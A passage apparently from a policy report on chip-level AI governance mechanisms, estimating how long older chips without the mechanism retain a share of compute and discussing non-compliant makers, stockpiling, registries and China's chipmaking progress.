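If compute doubles only every 18 months, the share after three years is 25%, and it takes six years to reach 6%.

The old chips remain as powerful as before, even though their share of AI compute has fallen to 6%. That 6% is all the AI compute that existed when the first new chips shipped, so in the wrong hands it could still train any model that could be trained then, and better algorithms would let it train more capable ones. A much smaller part of it would be enough for a large run, since 100,000 old H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

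The example is also optimistic in assuming that every new chip carries the mechanism. If a tenth of new compute came from makers that refused to include it, the share without it after three years would be

6.25% + 0.10 × 93.75% ≈ 16%

and it would never fall below 10%. Owners would also have a reason to stockpile old chips before the rules took effect. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body register AI chips that lack the mechanism and watch for secret stockpiles. They think it could probably exempt consumer GPUs. A firmware licence of the kind Petrie proposes could reach existing chips much sooner, but only if their owners installed it, and with weaker security.

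States can impose such a mechanism only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this period may last no longer than it takes to develop and deploy the hardware. Assessments of China's progress differ widely. Ansari cites one source that places the country's chipmaking generations behind in key areas and another that describes its domestic designs as nearly equal to recent Western ones. If the second is closer to the truth, a mechanism that covers most Western chips in 2033 could still miss a large part of the world's new compute.
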